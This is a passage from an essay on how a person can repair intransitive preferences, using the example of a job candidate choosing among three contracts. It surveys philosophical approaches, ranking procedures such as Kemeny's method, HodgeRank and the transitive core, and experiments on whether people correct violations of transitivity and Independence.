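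Schmidt (2023), in *Facts about incoherence as non-evidential epistemic reasons*, argues that the fact that someone's beliefs are incoherent can be a reason to suspend judgement, even though it isn't evidence about the question at issue. If something similar holds for preferences, finding the cycle gives the candidate a reason to stop relying on all three preferences until she has looked at them again, but not a reason to reverse any particular one.

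### The ways out of a cycle

She can remove the cycle by reversing a preference, by becoming indifferent, or by suspending a preference, which leaves a gap. The last column lists the contracts to which she would then prefer no other:

| What she changes | Transitive? | Complete? | She may sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses C over A | Yes | Yes | A |
| Becomes indifferent between A and C | No | Yes | A |
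| Suspends C over A | No | No | A |
| Suspends A over B and B over C | Yes | No | B or C |
| Suspends all three | Yes | No | Any |
| Becomes indifferent among all three | Yes | Yes | Any |

Suspending only the preference for C over A removes the cycle but still violates transitivity. The only consistent way to fill the gap is to prefer A to C, so suspending the preference eventually leads to the same ranking as reversing it. Becoming indifferent between A and C is worse, because Gustafsson gives a money pump for exactly that pattern of preferences.

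If she suspends two preferences and keeps only C over A, her preferences are transitive but incomplete, and she can fill the gaps later. This option suits someone who trusts one of her comparisons and doubts the other two.

Suspending all three also removes the incoherence, but it leaves her with no opinion about the jobs. *Coherence and Incoherence* (2025) argues that attitudes can avoid incoherence without being coherent, since a random collection of unrelated attitudes contains no conflict. On its view, coherence depends on some attitudes supporting others. Suspension is therefore sensible as a temporary step, but she will eventually want preferences supported by what she cares about.

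### Has she overlooked or misjudged something?

Before she revises any preference, she should check whether she has described the contracts fully. If a feature appears only in some comparisons, as cowardice did for Maurice, she may have no cycle to repair. She may also have overlooked, in some comparisons, a feature that one contract always has. Suppose the full professor has to run the department, and she thought of this only when she compared A with C. If she also counts it against A when she compares A with B, she may come to prefer B. Her ranking would then be B, C, A, and she would have a good reason for the one preference she reversed.

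A known bias can also show which preference is mistaken. Suppose someone can have five lovely plates, the same five plus ten ugly ones, or five ordinary plates. She prefers the large set to the lovely one because it contains more plates, the lovely set to the ordinary one, and the ordinary set to the large one because its plates are better on average. She should clearly give up the last preference. Judging by the average misled her, because she could take the large set, throw away the ugly plates and keep the five lovely ones, which she likes better than the ordinary ones.

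*Heuristics and Biases in a Purported Counterexample* (Voorhoeve 2008) uses this kind of argument against Rachels's and Temkin's spectrum cases. People's tendency to judge by similarity, together with findings about how they evaluate painful episodes, can explain why their preferences about long pains form a cycle. Voorhoeve concludes that we should be suspicious of those preferences and that they are not sufficient grounds for giving up acyclicity. Michael Huemer, who also defends transitivity, has argued that people tend to misjudge how small quantities add up.

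If the candidate used the rule that ignores differences in pay below $700, this argument discredits her preferences for A over B and B over C. It doesn't affect her preference for C over A, the one comparison in which she took pay into account. She should then suspend the first two preferences and, because she still prefers C to A, rule out contract A for now. She can test whether she used the rule by asking whether she would also give up $500 for a title that was only slightly grander. Under the rule she would, because once she ignores pay, any difference in prestige decides the choice.

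But a bad method can still produce a correct preference. She should compare A with B and B with C again, giving the $500 its full weight. If she still prefers A to B and B to C, the bias no longer explains these preferences, and she should instead doubt her preference for C over A.

### Keeping what has better support

In reflective equilibrium, a method that philosophers associate with John Rawls, a person moves back and forth between her particular judgements and her general principles, adjusting either until they support each other. The candidate could start from the principle that rank and pay each have a fixed value to her. Her preferences then make these claims:

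- A over B: being a full rather than an associate professor is worth more than the step from $5,000 to $5,500.
- B over C: being an associate rather than an assistant professor is worth more than the step from $5,500 to $6,000.
- C over A: the two promotions together are worth less than the two steps in pay together.

Each promotion is worth more to her than the $500 it costs, but the two together are worth less than the $1,000 they cost. These claims can't all be true if rank and pay have fixed values, no matter how she values money.

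She can now test each claim against the rest of what she thinks. If she cares mainly about the security of being an associate professor, and would never have given up $500 a year for the further title alone, then her preference for A over B has the weakest support, and she should sign B. If she remembers turning down better-paid work outside the university because she wanted to become a full professor, her preference for C over A looks like the mistake.

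Two people who start with the same cycle can end up with different rankings this way, and both may be reasonable. A defender of cycles, such as Baumann, could also reject the principle that the values are fixed. She would then need another principle that supports all three preferences, and it is hard to find one that does more than restate them.

### Changing as little as possible

Theories of belief revision describe how to accept a new belief while giving up as few old ones as possible. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson applied the same idea to preferences in *Changes in preference* (1995). Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, illustrates Hansson's approach with someone who prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one. After trying the menus, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan food. She can keep the new preference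 and remain consistent in three ways:

| New ranking | Preferences that differ from the old ranking |
|---|---|
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | 2 |
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | 2 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | 3 |

Requiring the smallest change rules out the last ranking but leaves the others tied. She can break the tie if she has marked some preferences as the last to change.

Grüne-Yanoff defends a principle of conservatism, under which a person may keep a preference that fits with her others until her reasons against it are at least as good as her reasons for it. Revising preferences takes effort, especially when they come from appetite or addiction. An old preference may also preserve the result of reasoning she has since forgotten. People also need fairly stable preferences to make long-term plans and to remain recognisably themselves.

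These considerations help the candidate less than they help the diner. Hansson's approach keeps the diner's new preference and adjusts the old ones, but the candidate may have formed all three of her preferences on the same afternoon, in which case reversing any one of them is an equally small change. If she had preferred A to B and B to C for years, and first compared C with A when the dean asked, conservatism would favour keeping the two older preferences. But if the new comparison taught her something, she should keep the new preference and revise one of the others.

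Counting preferences can also give arbitrary results. Suppose we add a fourth contract, A minus $20, and the candidate prefers both A and C to it but prefers it to B. She can now get a consistent ranking by reversing only B over C, whereas putting A or B first requires two reversals, so the smallest change is to sign C. If we add B minus $20 instead, and she still prefers it to C, the smallest change is to reverse C over A and sign A. A slightly worse copy of a contract shouldn't decide which career she has. We should instead count how many independent judgements depend on a preference, so two preferences that rest on the same view about prestige should not count twice.

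For the same reason, the smallest change isn't always the best. Grüne-Yanoff imagines that the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef. Whatever turned the diner against one may then be a reason to prefer Chinese food to both, even though that ranking requires the largest change. Similarly, if the candidate finds that she has been undervaluing pay, that single change of opinion may lead her to reverse two preferences, A over B and B over C.

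### Does an incoherent agent have a reason to change?

All these grounds assume that the candidate wants to repair her preferences. Katja Grace has asked whether an incoherent agent has any reason, by its own standards, to become more coherent rather than less. An agent that loses money through a cycle also regarded each exchange as an improvement. Grace asks why it should reform because of the loss and ignore the improvements.

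Grace gives the example of an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will pay $2 for an apple and then sell it for $1 without regarding either exchange as a loss. By repeating these exchanges it can lose any amount, so it seems to be implicitly indifferent between all amounts of money. If it also values a loaf of bread at $2, it seems to be implicitly indifferent between the bread and any amount of money. Grace compares this to logic, where everything follows from a contradiction. An agent that can justify any evaluation can justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent.

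But the inference to total indifference relies on transitivity, which this agent violates. The agent may prefer $2 to $1, and Grace herself notes that slightly incoherent people don't seem to regard everything as equally good. One reply to her is that people who keep swapping will eventually compare what they have with what they had three swaps ago. The candidate would see that she has the same contract and $60 less, which is worse by her own standards unless she enjoys the swapping.

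That reply shows that she has a reason to object to the result, but Grace could still ask why this comparison should outweigh the others. Suppose the candidate could change her preferences just before she faced the Upfront Money Pump. If she kept the cycle, she would end up with A minus $20. If she switched to one of the rankings (A, B, C), (C, A, B) or (B, C, A), she would end up with the option she ranked first. Before any change, she prefers both A and C to A minus $20, but she prefers A minus $20 to B.

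So by her present preferences, two of these repairs are improvements and the third makes things worse. Someone who expects to meet the dean therefore has a reason to become coherent, though not in just any way, which answers Grace's question for her case. But she can't use her present preferences to pick the best repair, because choosing a repair amounts to choosing among A, B and C again.

Another reply is that creatures whose inconsistencies harm them tend to die out or lose to competitors. This may explain why the creatures we meet are fairly coherent, but it doesn't give any of them a reason to change.

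### When to leave a cycle alone

Repairing a cycle may not be worth the effort, even for someone who accepts that it is irrational. If the candidate thinks her cycle has a 1% chance of ever costing her $20, removing it saves her 20 cents on average, which is not worth an evening of thought. The no-luck premise doesn't change this, because it concerns whether her preferences are rational, not whether fixing them is a good use of her time.

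How much harm a preference cycle does depends on which other agents are around. *Agency and Coherence*, an online essay, points out that an environment without other agents contains traps only by chance, whereas coherent agents will actively exploit incoherent ones. Some harm doesn't require an exploiter, however. AI Impacts describes a company that goes through three chief executives with different views of what is valuable. One expands into textiles and the next cuts everything outside the main business, so the company wastes effort even if nobody is trying to thwart anyone. A cycle among careers could be wasteful in the same way for someone who keeps retraining, while a cycle among lunches probably does no harm.

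A careless repair can also add mistakes. Suppose there is a correct ranking of the contracts and exactly one of the candidate's preferences is mistaken. If she reverses one at random, she has a one in three chance of correcting the mistake. Otherwise she keeps it and adds another, so on average she ends up with 4/3 mistakes instead of one. If two of her preferences were mistaken, a random reversal would reduce the average from 2 to 5/3, but someone who generally trusts her comparisons should think one mistake more likely than two. If she still has no reason to choose one repair over another by Friday, she can draw lots for a contract and leave her preferences as they are.

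## What procedures turn inconsistent preferences into a consistent ranking?

The candidate has only three preferences, so she can reconsider each in turn. Someone with hundreds of comparisons can't easily do that, but statisticians and economists have devised procedures that turn inconsistent comparisons into a ranking. We can apply three of these procedures to the university contracts. Suppose the candidate has thought about the contracts again and can now say how strong each preference is. She would give up at most $20 of salary to have A instead of B, $60 to have B instead of C, and $100 to have C instead of A.

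### Reversing as little as possible

In 1961 Patrick Slater proposed choosing the ranking that reverses the fewest preferences, which leaves the candidate with a three-way tie. John Kemeny's related method of 1959 combines the rankings of several voters, and counts each reversal once for every voter who disagrees with it. For one person, we can count each reversal by the strength of the preference instead:

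| Ranking | Preferences it reverses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | A over B | $20 |
| C, A, B | B over C | $60 |
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | $80 |
| A, B, C | C over A | $100 |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | $120 |
| A, C, B | B over C, C over A | $160 |

The ranking B, C, A has the lowest total, so she gives up her weakest preference and signs B. With more options, cycles can overlap, and reversing one fairly strong preference may be better than reversing several weak ones.

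Three contracts can be ranked in only six ways, but ten can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways and twenty in more than two quintillion. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) point out in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* that finding Kemeny's ranking is NP-hard, which means that no known method always finds the best ranking without the work growing explosively as options are added. This matters more for ranking a film catalogue than for ranking one person's job options, because a computer can still check all 479 million rankings of a dozen jobs.

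### A ranking and a circular remainder

The procedure that Jiang and colleagues propose, now usually called HodgeRank, avoids this difficulty. It gives each option a score so that the differences between scores match the stated strengths as closely as possible, by minimising the sum of the squared errors. When someone has compared every pair once, each option's score is the sum of its margins over the others, with losses counted as negative, divided by the number of options:

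- A: (20 − 100)/3 = −26.67
- B: (60 − 20)/3 = 13.33
- C: (100 − 60)/3 = 13.33

B and C tie, $40 above A. Comparing these scores with the stated strengths shows what the ranking leaves out:

| Preference | Stated strength | Difference in scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | $20 | −$40 | $60 |
| B over C | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| C over A | $100 | $40 | $60 |

The remainder is a pure cycle of $60 a step. No scores can reproduce any of it, because differences between scores always add up to zero around a loop, whereas the stated strengths add up to $180. Jiang and colleagues call this total the curl. They compare it to exchange rates, which no set of prices can fit if a trader can profit by changing one currency into a second, then a third, and then back into the first.

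They also use the size of the remainder to judge how far to trust the ranking. The squares of the candidate's stated strengths add up to 14,000, and the squares of the score differences add up to 3,200. The ranking therefore accounts for 23% of the total and the cycle for the other 77%, so she has good reason not to rely on the scores.

If there are many options, it also matters where the inconsistency lies. Jiang and colleagues imagine a group of gourmets who can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The overall ranking is then reliable between the groups but not within them. Other inconsistencies appear only in larger sets of options. If someone compares six careers in only six pairs: A with B, B with C, and so on until F with A, her preferences can run in a circle through all six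 even though no three of them form a circle.

### Keeping only what no third option contradicts

*The transitive core* (Nishimura, 2018) uses only the direction of each preference. Suppose someone prefers X to Y. A third option Z conflicts with this preference if she considers Y at least as good as Z and Z at least as good as X, with a strict preference in at least one of these two comparisons. The transitive core keeps the preference for X over Y only if no third option conflicts with it.

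The candidate prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each of these preferences conflicts with the other two taken together, so the transitive core ranks no contract above another.

Any procedure that ignores the strengths of her preferences and the names of the contracts must give this result. If we rename A as B, B as C and C as A, her cycle stays the same, so the procedure must keep either all three preferences or none. Keeping all three would make the ranking intransitive, so it must keep none. Nishimura proves that the transitive core is the only procedure that satisfies six conditions, including that it ignore names and keep every preference that isn't part of a cycle.

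The transitive core is more useful for the coffee drinker, who can't taste a single extra lump of sugar but prefers three lumps to one. She likes two lumps and three equally when she compares them directly, but she prefers three to one and doesn't prefer two to one, so the transitive core ranks three above two. Similar reasoning ranks two above one. In general, if someone fails to notice differences in value below some threshold, the transitive core recovers the ranking she would have if she noticed them all, provided that the options vary enough.

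The rule requires her to compare every pair. If she prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C, the rule would discard both preferences, even though they form no cycle. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018), in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, extend the general approach to risky prospects by looking for the largest part of a person's preferences that is transitive, satisfies the independence axiom and coheres with the rest.

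### Why the results differ

The procedures disagree because they suit different kinds of error. Reversing as little as possible suits someone who occasionally gets a comparison backwards, most often when the preference is weak. Least squares suits someone who gets every comparison somewhat wrong, with independent errors of similar size. For the candidate, it treats all three preferences as overstated by $60, which reverses A over B and turns B over C into a tie. The transitive core doesn't rely on a guess about the size of her errors, so when all three preferences conflict, it gives her no reason to single out one as mistaken.

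Least squares can also put a different contract first than the smallest change does. To compare B with C, it gives a weight of two-thirds to her direct preference for B by $60, and one-third to the indirect comparison through A, which favours C by $120. These cancel out, so B and C tie. If she preferred C to A by $110 instead of $100, least squares would put C $3.33 ahead of B, while the smallest change would still put B first.

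A variant of least squares adds up the sizes of the errors instead of their squares, so a single badly mistaken figure matters less. It doesn't help when there is only one cycle. The candidate can make her preference strengths consistent by taking a total of $180 off them, split however she likes, and different splits can produce any of the six rankings.

Adding slightly worse copies of a contract can also change the result, as it can when we only count reversals. Suppose the university also offers A minus $10. She prefers A to it by $10, prefers it to B by $10, and prefers C to it by $110. Least squares now puts C $30 above B, because she strongly prefers C to two versions of what is really the same job. The smallest change still puts B first, but it would put C first if the university instead added three copies of A with $1, $2 and $3 off the salary. Putting B first would then reverse four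 preferences with a total strength of $74, while putting C first would reverse only one, with a strength of $60.

The transitive core does better here because it keeps the one comparison the candidate has no reason to doubt. If the university adds A minus $10, the transitive core ranks A above that contract, even though this preference is part of a cycle, and leaves all other pairs unranked.

### Measuring inconsistency

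A person may want to know how inconsistent her preferences are before deciding whether to repair them. The simplest measure, which goes back to Kendall and Smith, counts the sets of three options that form a cycle. It gives a cycle of strong preferences the same weight as a cycle of weak ones.

Thomas Saaty's consistency ratio takes the strength of preferences into account. He asked people how many times better one option is than another and put the answers in a table. The table's largest eigenvalue, λ, equals the number of options, n, if the answers are perfectly consistent, and is larger otherwise. His consistency index is (λ − n)/(n − 1), and the consistency ratio divides this by the average index for tables filled in at random. He suggested that people reconsider their answers if the ratio is above 0.1.

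With three options, λ is 1 + r + 1/r, where r is the cube root of the product of the three ratios around the loop. Suppose the candidate judges A twice as good as B, B twice as good as C, and C twice as good as A. Then r is 2, λ is 3.5 and the index is 0.25. The average index for random tables of this size is about 0.58, so the ratio is 0.43, far above the limit. But if she judges each contract only 1.3 times as good as the next, the ratio is about 0.06, and she passes the test even though her preferences still form a complete cycle. The ratio may be a reasonable check on how carefully someone answered, but a low value doesn't show that her preferences are transitive.

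*A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) starts from choices instead of stated strengths of preference. It compares a choice with a ranking by counting how many available options the ranking places above the chosen one. The best-fitting ranking is the one with the lowest average count, and that average is the swaps index. If the candidate chooses once from each pair of contracts, the index is 1/3, and the rankings that reverse only one of her preferences fit equally well. If she also picks A when all three are available, the index falls to 1/4, and the ranking A, B, C fits best. Unlike the earlier results, the index ignores how much she would pay.

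An older measure, by Houtman and Maks, counts how many choices we would have to discard to make the rest consistent. It gives the same score to someone who once picks her second-best option out of ten and someone who once picks her worst. The swaps index counts one swap in the first case and nine in the second, which better reflects how much each person loses.

Apesteguia and Ballester also consider people who have a true ranking but sometimes make mistakes. They prove that their procedure finds a person's true ranking if the data cover every menu and, for any two options, she picks the better one more often than the worse one from menus that contain both. Several standard models of random error meet this second condition, but it can fail if she often overlooks good options. Lu (2023) extends the result to ordinary consumer purchases, where the number of possible baskets is infinite, and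 finds that only some models of behaviour satisfy the corresponding condition.

The theorem is less helpful for someone like the candidate. If we know only her choices from pairs, and she makes the same three choices every time, no ranking can meet the condition, because whatever her true ranking is, she always picks the worse option from at least one pair.

### Money as a measure

We can also measure inconsistency by how much money someone could extract from the candidate. If she paid the most she was willing to pay for each swap, going around the cycle once would cost her $180. The smallest total adjustment that would make her three preference strengths consistent is also $180.

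Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, prove a similar result about shopping. In their example, a consumer buys one unit of the first good and two of the second when they cost $1 and $2 a unit. When the prices are swapped, she buys two of the first and one of the second. She pays $5 each time, although the other basket would have cost $4. A trader who bought each basket when it cost $4 could sell both to her for $5 each and make $2 in total.

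They show that, for any record of purchases, the most such a trader could make equals the least value the consumer could have wasted, whatever her tastes. They assume that she values goods in money and maximizes that value minus what she pays. Earlier measures by Echenique and colleagues and by Smeulders and colleagues use one trading cycle at a time, or an average over cycles, so they give lower figures.

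Lanier and colleagues also use the result to recover preferences from bad choices. Suppose a consumer chooses perfectly for the prices she has in mind, but those prices are out of date. If they follow the same overall distribution as the real prices, the utility function that implies the least waste approaches her true one as more data come in. This helps with that kind of mistake, but it wouldn't help someone whose preferences are themselves circular.

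Their measure is also stricter than transitivity. A consumer with complete and transitive preferences can score above zero if, for example, the amount she would pay for a good depends on how much money she has. So a positive score doesn't by itself show that her preferences need repair.

### Never overruling a choice

The procedures described so far treat some of a person's choices or judgements as mistakes. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a more cautious criterion for economists who use a person's choices to judge what is good for her. It ranks X above Y only if she never chooses Y when X is available.

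This criterion can't produce a cycle if we know what she would choose from every finite menu. Suppose it did, and consider the menu that contains all the options in the cycle. She must choose one of them, but the criterion ranks another option on the menu above it. That means she never chooses the lower-ranked option when the higher-ranked one is available, which contradicts the choice she just made.

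If we know only the candidate's choices from pairs, the criterion ranks the contracts in a circle. If she also picks A from all three, it ranks A above B and B above C, but leaves A and C unranked because she has chosen each when the other was available. A is then the only unbeaten contract. If she had picked B or C from all three instead, that contract would be unbeaten. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other criterion ranks more options without sometimes overruling a choice. But the criterion is useless to the candidate herself, because she has to pick from all three contracts before it can identify the unbeaten one.

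Ignoring how often people make each choice also has a drawback. Suppose someone makes 100 choices that fit a pattern Apesteguia and Ballester describe. She picks A over B 45 times, B over C 45 times, C over A five times, and B from all three five times. The swaps index selects the ranking A, B, C, which requires only ten swaps. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion instead ranks C above A, because she never chose A when C was available. If the five choices of C over A were slips, the criterion gives them too much weight. But if they were the only times she compared the two directly, it is less clear that we should overrule them.

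Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to leave out choices made in confusing conditions. They also discuss which features of a situation belong in the description of an option. A car's colour belongs there because it stays the same whoever chooses the car, but the time at which a person chooses does not, because it is a fact about the act of choosing.

This distinction causes trouble for Maurice, who thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering. He is a coward only if he makes the choice himself, so on this view cowardice isn't part of the option of staying at home. He picks Rome when all three options are available, and mountaineering when the only alternative is home, so he never stays at home when he could go mountaineering. A travel agent who used the criterion would conclude that mountaineering is better for him than staying at home. But if the agent decides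 for him, Maurice can stay at home without being a coward, which is what he wants most. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may draw the distinction differently, and the agent clearly should do so here.

### Is the nearest ranking the right one?

A common objection is that such procedures find the consistent ranking closest to a person's existing preferences, which may not be the one she has most reason to hold. Cailloux and Destercke describe a recruiter who discovers that his past decisions were biased against some social group. He wants a ranking of applicants that contradicts those decisions, but a procedure that stays close to them would preserve the bias.

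Suppose the self-torturer always prefers the higher of two settings, with the money it brings, except that he prefers 0 to 1,000. The ranking that reverses the fewest preferences puts 1,000 first. It reverses only that one preference, whereas any ranking that keeps 0 above 1,000 must reverse at least 999. The transitive core also drops the preference for 0 over 1,000. It ranks 999 above 998, and so on down to 1, but leaves 0 and 1,000 unranked. Nishimura discusses preferences of this form and suggests that the one exception may be a mistake, but it is the preference the self-torturer should be most confident about.

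The usual reply is that a procedure should narrow down what a person needs to think about and leave the decision to them. Here it picks out the one preference that conflicts with all the others, and the self-torturer can confirm that he would rather be free of pain. He can then require the ranking to keep 0 above 1,000 and run the procedure again. This isn't enough, because 1,000 rankings now tie with 999 reversals each, and all but one of them put setting 999 first. To get sensible advice, he has to add other judgements he is sure of, such as that 0 is better than any excruciating setting.

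The reply works better for the candidate. Both the smallest change and least squares put A last, so she can start by asking whether she is willing to give up the full professorship. Their agreement is only weak evidence, since both use the same three figures. She should first check whether she would really give up $100 to have C instead of A. If she would give up only $10, both procedures would put C last, and the smallest change would put A first.

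## How do people respond when shown that their preferences are inconsistent?

Repairing cyclic preferences is worth discussing only if some people have them and would want to be rid of them. Psychologists and economists have tested both in experiments by looking for cycles in people's choices and telling people about the inconsistencies they find.

### How common are cycles?

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Tversky ran with five gambles, a to e. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00. At each step from a to e, the chance of winning rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents, so gamble e offered an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. The expected value also rose at each step, from $1.46 for a to $1.83 for e.

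Each gamble's card gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore small differences in the chance of winning, as his threshold rule predicts. They would then choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but would choose e over a.

Tversky first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices looked most like this. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose from each pair of gambles 20 times in all. He counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if she chose it more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight had intransitive preferences, and for five of them the result was statistically significant. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80%, d over e 85%, and e over a 85%.

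Because Tversky selected these students, we can't infer from the experiment how common cycles are. He also gave the gambles to 36 students he hadn't selected, and 13 of them met his screening test. But someone with transitive preferences can also meet that test, for example by ranking the gambles e, a, b, c, d. When Tversky made the differences in probability larger, only six of the 36 met it.

A student whose preferences are never cyclic can also produce figures like these. Suppose she ranks three options from best to worst, and each day her ranking is equally likely to be ABC, BCA or CAB. She will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, even though her ranking is transitive every day. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) that much apparent intransitivity is variation of this kind. They reconsider Tversky's data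 and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and conclude that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity is lacking.

We can check this explanation against Tversky's figures. A ranking can include at most four of the five preferences in a cycle of five gambles. So if a student always has some ranking, the five percentages can't add up to more than 400%, apart from chance. For the student above they add up to 410%, and chance could explain the excess, since she made only 20 choices per pair.

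Another student fits the explanation less well. She chose a over b every time and b over e 55% of the time, so she should have chosen a over e at least 55% of the time. She did so only 20% of the time. A gap this large would be unlikely in a single comparison but is less surprising when we look through dozens.

People also make mistakes when choosing, which can make a consistent ranking look intransitive. Suppose someone ranks three options A, B, C but picks the wrong one in a tenth of her choices. If she chooses once between each pair, her choices will form a cycle 9% of the time. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, re-examined Tversky's claim because his analysis had not allowed each participant to have a different true ranking. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) tested for intransitivity with a statistical model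 of errors.

Repeating the choices helps separate slips from real cycles. Suppose two people each make three pairwise choices twice, with an independent 10% chance of error on each choice. The one with transitive preferences would show the same cycle both times less than 1% of the time, whereas the one with a real cycle would do so 53% of the time. *Risky decision making*, published in 2016, concluded that the earlier evidence for systematic intransitivity was not decisive, because transitive models could also explain it.

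More recent experiments have not settled the question. Butler and Pogrebna report that cycles can be the most common pattern of choices among their specially designed lotteries, even after considering transitive explanations that allow for chance. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) gave 237 people two sets of three gambles, and 28% produced at least one cycle. Another 112 people saw the same gambles in a simpler format, and 45% produced at least one.

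These rates are hard to interpret. Someone who has a consistent ranking but makes mistakes in a fifth of her choices would produce at least one cycle 29% of the time, and someone who tossed a coin for every choice would do so 44% of the time. Someone who has preferential gaps among all the gambles, and picks arbitrarily when made to choose, would produce cycles as often as the coin-tosser. So some of these cycles may reflect preferential gaps rather than cyclic preferences.

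Some people probably have real cycles over options designed to produce them. We can't infer from these experiments how often people have cycles over ordinary jobs or apartments, because the researchers chose gambles they expected to produce cycles. Psychologists still disagree about what causes the cycles. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) compares accounts in which people weigh all the attributes against each other with accounts in which they don't.

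### Arguing with the participants

Tversky interviewed his participants, including 15 students who had chosen between imaginary college applicants in a second experiment. None of the 15 had realised that their choices were intransitive. A few firmly denied it and asked to see his records. Most interviewees thought that people's preferences are transitive and ought to be.

One student, shown that his preferences formed a cycle, said he must have made a mistake somewhere. But when Tversky explained the threshold rule to him, he called it reasonable and said he had probably made some decisions that way. He seems not to have noticed that he had accepted both transitivity and a rule that violates it. Judged by his first reaction alone, he would have seemed firmly committed to transitivity.

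In the 1960s Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people choices designed to lead them to violate various axioms, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their choices. Tversky cites MacCrimmon's 1965 dissertation on business executives as evidence that people tend to make their choices transitive when shown that they form a cycle. But someone who has just discussed her choices with an expert on decisions may change them out of politeness or embarrassment.

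In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky used the Allais paradox to give people arguments for and against Independence. In the paradox, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Together, these preferences violate Independence, because the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options.

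Slovic and Tversky showed participants an argument for following the Independence axiom and an argument for violating it, and few changed their choices. The study had only 29 participants and the choices were hypothetical, but according to Herweg and colleagues, Humphrey and Kruse found much the same in 2024 and 2025 using current experimental standards. So explaining a violation of Independence doesn't always lead people to correct it, at least when they also hear the case against the axiom.

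### Choosing between an axiom and one's choices

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let people say in advance which axioms they wanted to follow. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first saw each axiom as a rule about coloured circles, which stood for unspecified lotteries. They could adopt the rule and have it determine their choice, or choose for themselves. If a participant adopted transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C, she would automatically be given A over C. The participants knew that any of their decisions, including whether to adopt a rule, might determine their payment.

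The six axioms were:

- transitivity
- Independence
- branch independence, a close relative of Independence
- stochastic dominance
- the condition about smaller menus that Sen's dinner guest violates
- consistency, which requires making the same choice again when the same options come up

Nielsen and Rehbeck also included an opposite for each axiom. For transitivity, the opposite was that if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose C over A.

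On average, about 85% of participants adopted each axiom and about 10% adopted its opposite. Transitivity and independence were each adopted by 83%. The participants then chose among lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because they tend to produce violations. Of those who had adopted transitivity, 43% violated it at least once. Overall, people who had adopted an axiom violated it about as often as those who hadn't.

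Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed each participant every conflict between her choices and the rules she had adopted. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Changed nothing | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Opposite of transitivity | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% | 27% |
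| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Opposite of Independence | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% | 10% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

("Other" covers people who changed both, and people who changed their choices but still violated the rule.)

When participants resolved a conflict between their choices and transitivity by changing only one of the two, they almost always changed their choices. When the conflict was with Independence, they changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the axiom, but in nearly half of these conflicts they changed nothing.

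Tiredness may explain some of the cases in which people changed nothing. Participants left 31% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, though this difference could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, participants had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of using a rule. They adopted more rules and so had more conflicts, and the share they left alone rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last.

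### What the opposite rules tell us

The opposite rules help show whether participants were just doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Someone who accepts any rule she is shown should accept the opposites too, and most people didn't. The contrast between transitivity and its opposite is large even among people who adopted the opposite, since none of them resolved a conflict just by changing their choices to fit it. The numbers are small, but general obedience to rules doesn't explain this result.

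The evidence for Independence is much weaker. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 34% of conflicts, but they also changed them to fit its opposite in 24%. Nielsen and Rehbeck then ran an online experiment with 500 people that concentrated on Independence, and both figures were 31%. Independence was still more popular: 75% of people had adopted it, against 25% for its opposite. But once people had adopted a rule, they were as willing to change their choices to fit the opposite as to fit Independence.

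The online participants also took a test of questions that tend to have a tempting wrong answer. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit Independence in 36% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those who scored above average changed their choices in 27% and dropped the axiom in 30%. If careful thought led people to follow Independence, we would expect the opposite pattern. This is only a correlation, but it should make us hesitate to treat these revisions as considered judgements.

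Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They found that people want to follow all the axioms, but treat only violations of transitivity and of the condition about smaller menus as mistakes. The new experiment concentrated on the condition about smaller menus, so the result for transitivity seems to rest on the original 41 conflicts.

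Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more demanding axioms even when someone points them out. This is plausible for Independence, which requires comparing mixtures of lotteries. A violation of transitivity is easier to see because it can be shown as a cycle of three choices. People may therefore respond differently to the two violations partly because they understand one axiom better than the other, so we can't conclude that those who kept violating Independence had thought about it and rejected it.

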